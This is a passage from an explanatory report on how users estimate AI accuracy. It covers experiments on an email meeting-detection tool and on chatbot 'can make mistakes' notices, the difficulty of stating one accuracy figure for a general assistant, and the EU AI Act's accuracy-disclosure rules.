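| Users' mean estimate after use | 70.9% | 57.5% |
| Mean acceptance after use (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

People thought the version with more false alarms was 13 points more accurate, and they were more willing to use and recommend it. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the version with fewer false alarms, as many designers assume. The researchers' explanation is that users could easily ignore a wrong highlight but had to schedule a missed meeting themselves. Misses were also easy to notice because participants had to deal with every email. The researchers contrast this with a film recommender, whose misses would usually stay hidden.

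The emails also differed between the versions. The counts in the table imply that people with the first version received 7 meeting requests and people with the second received 13. The second group had to enter 8 meetings by hand, compared with 2 for the first. Some of the second group's dissatisfaction may have come from the extra work rather than the type of error.

The wording of the accuracy question also makes it unclear which group judged the tool more accurately. The scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meeting", so participants may have been estimating the hit rate instead of overall accuracy. If so, people with the first version were almost exactly right (70.9% against a true 71%), while people with the second overestimated by about 19 points. If they were estimating overall accuracy, the first group overestimated by 21 points and the second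 by about 8.

Users also could not have told from a single accuracy figure that a highlight was very weak evidence of a request. The first version highlighted 71% of the emails with requests and 62% of the emails without them. People still found the tool helpful, perhaps because a correct highlight saved them typing.

The designs made people more accepting of the version that mostly missed requests. Acceptance after using this version was 5.23 among people who had first seen one of the designs and 4.56 among those who had seen none. The designs made no significant difference with the other version. When the designs were considered separately, the slider clearly reduced the loss of acceptance after use, the evidence for the accuracy display was weaker (p < .1), and the worked examples had no significant effect. These comparisons involved only about 20 people in each group. The slider apparently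 did not change how the tool performed, so users' belief that they had some control may have been enough to produce its effect.

These results do not show that the designs left people with more accurate beliefs after use, because the researchers did not report accuracy estimates separately for each design in the second experiment. The designs had no significant effect on how quickly or accurately people handled the emails.

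### Notices in chatbots

Modern chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer almost any question. Some of their answers contain hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed how people deal with hallucinations in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

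Their review separates whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether the answer affects their decision. Nearly all the studies they found measured the effect on decisions, and few measured suspicion directly. Like much of the older work on alarms, research on chatbot notices therefore shows a good deal about reliance but little about how many errors people expect.

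The most detailed experiment is in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Its 400 online participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from the model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random from good and bad versions. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the assistant might not know the user's full situation. Two other groups saw different changes, one of which marked the words the model was least sure of.

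The researchers counted only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For estimates, participants count in the table as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

| | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Estimates: followed helpful advice | 80% | 74% |
| Estimates: followed unhelpful advice | 61% | 53% |

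On the logic questions, people who saw the notice followed good advice slightly more and bad advice less. The ratio between the two rates rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). On the estimates, the ratio did not improve significantly. People with the notice followed both good and bad advice somewhat less, which prevents some mistakes but causes others.

The result for the logic questions is not very secure. Bo and colleagues tested this ratio for three changes to the advice, each on the logic questions and at three thresholds for the estimates. Only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, which could easily happen by chance. The notice did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. Participants could rethink their answers, but they could not do what the notice asked because the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources.

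At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the advice seemed accurate. People who had seen the notice did not give significantly lower ratings than people who had not, so on the logic questions the notice may have changed reliance without changing what people believed about the assistant. However, the rating is a rough measure, because people gave it after reading four pieces of advice and may have based it more on that advice than on the notice. Nobody asked them beforehand how many of the four they expected to be right.

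In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the familiar warning in a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. According to Blanchard and colleagues, students who saw the warning took about as much of ChatGPT's advice as students who did not. The students may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes, in which case the warning gave them no new information. The trial measured how much advice the students took, so their estimates of ChatGPT's accuracy could have changed without affecting the result.

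Spearing and colleagues (2025), also included in the review, found almost the reverse of what Bo and colleagues did. The researchers tried to make participants warier of AI as a source before showing them misinformation written by an AI. Participants then trusted AI less in general, but the false claims influenced their reasoning about as much as before. They had apparently accepted that AI is often wrong without applying this to the text they were reading.

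In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory survey, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people how likely short passages on finance, medicine and AI were to be correct. Some passages carried a notice, which for those on AI said that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". The passages on AI averaged 3.99 for likely correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. But Todkar does not compare this rating for passages with and without a notice, so the survey cannot show whether the notice lowered it.

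The survey gives a reason to doubt people's accounts of how notices affect them. Participants rated how much the notice had influenced their opinion of each passage. Passages with no notice averaged 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.23 to 3.40 for passages that had one. One participant said the notice made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence, which Todkar calls a transparency paradox. The effect is plausible, but a few comments cannot show how common it is.

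Users' existing attitudes may matter more than a general notice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was right and less likely to when it was wrong. Lowering everyone's trust would therefore help when the chatbot is wrong and do harm when it is right. How far the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how often the chatbot is right, which a general notice leaves out.

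Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation that posts a "can make mistakes" notice usually advertises its assistant too, and that an advertisement describing the assistant as reliable can cancel the doubt the notice was meant to raise. A notice also doesn't necessarily protect the organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

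### Descriptions of where an assistant fails

More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), whose work Blanchard and colleagues single out, gave people descriptions of the kinds of cases where an AI system tended to fail. On three tasks, these descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Talone's experiment with a search robot had a similar result when people knew which environments it performed badly in.

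A user who knows that an assistant is weak at arithmetic can check its arithmetic first, while a general notice that it "can make mistakes" gives no reason to start there. A single sample error in arithmetic might also lead the user to check arithmetic, but only if the user guessed that the error came from the arithmetic rather than the subject or length of the question. To know how many errors to expect, the user would still need an accuracy figure for each kind of question.

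None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table compared users who knew an assistant's overall error rate with users who did not. The nearest evidence comes from systems that do one narrow job, such as the email tool and the speed-dating model in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Telling people how accurate these systems were changed what they expected of them or how they used them. It is uncertain whether chatbot users would believe a figure like "wrong in 8% of answers", or apply it to their own questions.

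### Why one percentage is hard to state

The email tool did a single task, so its makers could calculate the percentage of its decisions that were correct, but a general assistant's accuracy depends on what people ask. In 2023, *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool* reported that ChatGPT answered 76% of a set of multiple-choice pharmacology questions correctly, but only 45% of those that required problem-solving. A student who used it only for problem-solving and relied on the overall figure would expect 24 errors in 100 answers and get 55.

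The same assistant can therefore be much more accurate for one person than for another. Suppose it is right on 98% of simple factual questions and 70% of calculations. It is then right 95% of the time for someone who asks nine factual questions for every calculation, but only 76% of the time for someone who asks for four calculations for every factual question. A maker could average over all its customers, but that figure might be inaccurate for almost all of them.

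In the same pharmacology test, ChatGPT also answered 23.1% of the questions inconsistently when the researchers changed the wording that introduced them. Testing with only one wording would miss this variation.

Accuracy for longer answers can be measured by the share of claims that are right or the share of answers with no errors. If an answer contains ten factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about 82% of such answers will be free of errors. The assistant's maker could truthfully advertise either figure. The 82% figure is more useful to someone who will copy out the whole answer, and the 98% figure to someone who needs a single fact from it.

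A model can also score far better alone than its users do with its help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what was wrong with a patient in ten written scenarios. Working alone, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. A claim of 95% accuracy would have been true of the models but a very poor guide to how well people did with them. The study's models are no longer recent, but newer ones would have the same problem if users left out important symptoms or misunderstood the reply.

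Companies often replace and alter their models, so accuracy figures can become outdated. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide*, a 2024 review, found that GPT-4 had exceeded 90% in only two of the tests it covered. In one of them, GPT-4 answered all 20 questions correctly, but a model that is right 86% of the time would get a perfect score on a test that short about once in 20 attempts. Those results are also a poor guide to the models people use today, so a notice that still quoted them would mislead users.

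Scores do not always improve. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes audits by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard found no false claims in answers from the search assistant Perplexity in 2024, but found them in 46% of its answers in August 2025. NewsGuard's report does not explain the change. Over the same period, the rate for the French company Mistral stayed at 37%. These percentages apply only to NewsGuard's test questions, but a user who knew just the 2024 result would have been badly misinformed about Perplexity's reliability in August 2025.

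A maker can avoid much of this by giving a narrower accuracy figure, along with the model version, kind of question and test date. Users would then have to decide which of several figures applied to their question, and the maker would have to repeat the tests after each update. Some assistants instead give a level of confidence with each answer, which applies to that answer and not to the assistant's overall accuracy.

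### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require the instructions for any high-risk AI system to state its accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and those that act as safety components in products such as machinery. Ordinary chatbots are not usually high-risk. Their providers must make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, according to the law firm CMS, but that disclosure does not include how often the system is wrong.

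Article 13 requires the instructions to give the accuracy that the maker found in testing and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. For example, instructions for a system that performs worse in poor light would need both an accuracy figure and a statement that poor light lowers it. This is closer than a single percentage to the information that helped people in the experiments by Talone and by Cabrera and colleagues.

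The EU AI Act does not specify which metric to use. A maker of the email tool could describe both versions as 50% accurate, or could report that one found 71% of requests and the other 38%. Recital 74 says only that accuracy should be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and Article 15 tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Brussels research centre, describes the variety of techniques and uses the law covers as a central difficulty in applying these rules. Article 15 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a maker cannot treat the declared figure as applying only at launch.

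Under the EU AI Act, the declaration is meant to help deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system in their work, understand its strengths and limitations. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must give the accuracy figures to the employer, but Articles 13 and 15 do not require it to give them to the applicants. A recruiter who works with the rankings every day may see the figures only if the employer passes them on, and the employer may give a general warning instead.

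These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as machinery. In 2026, lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.
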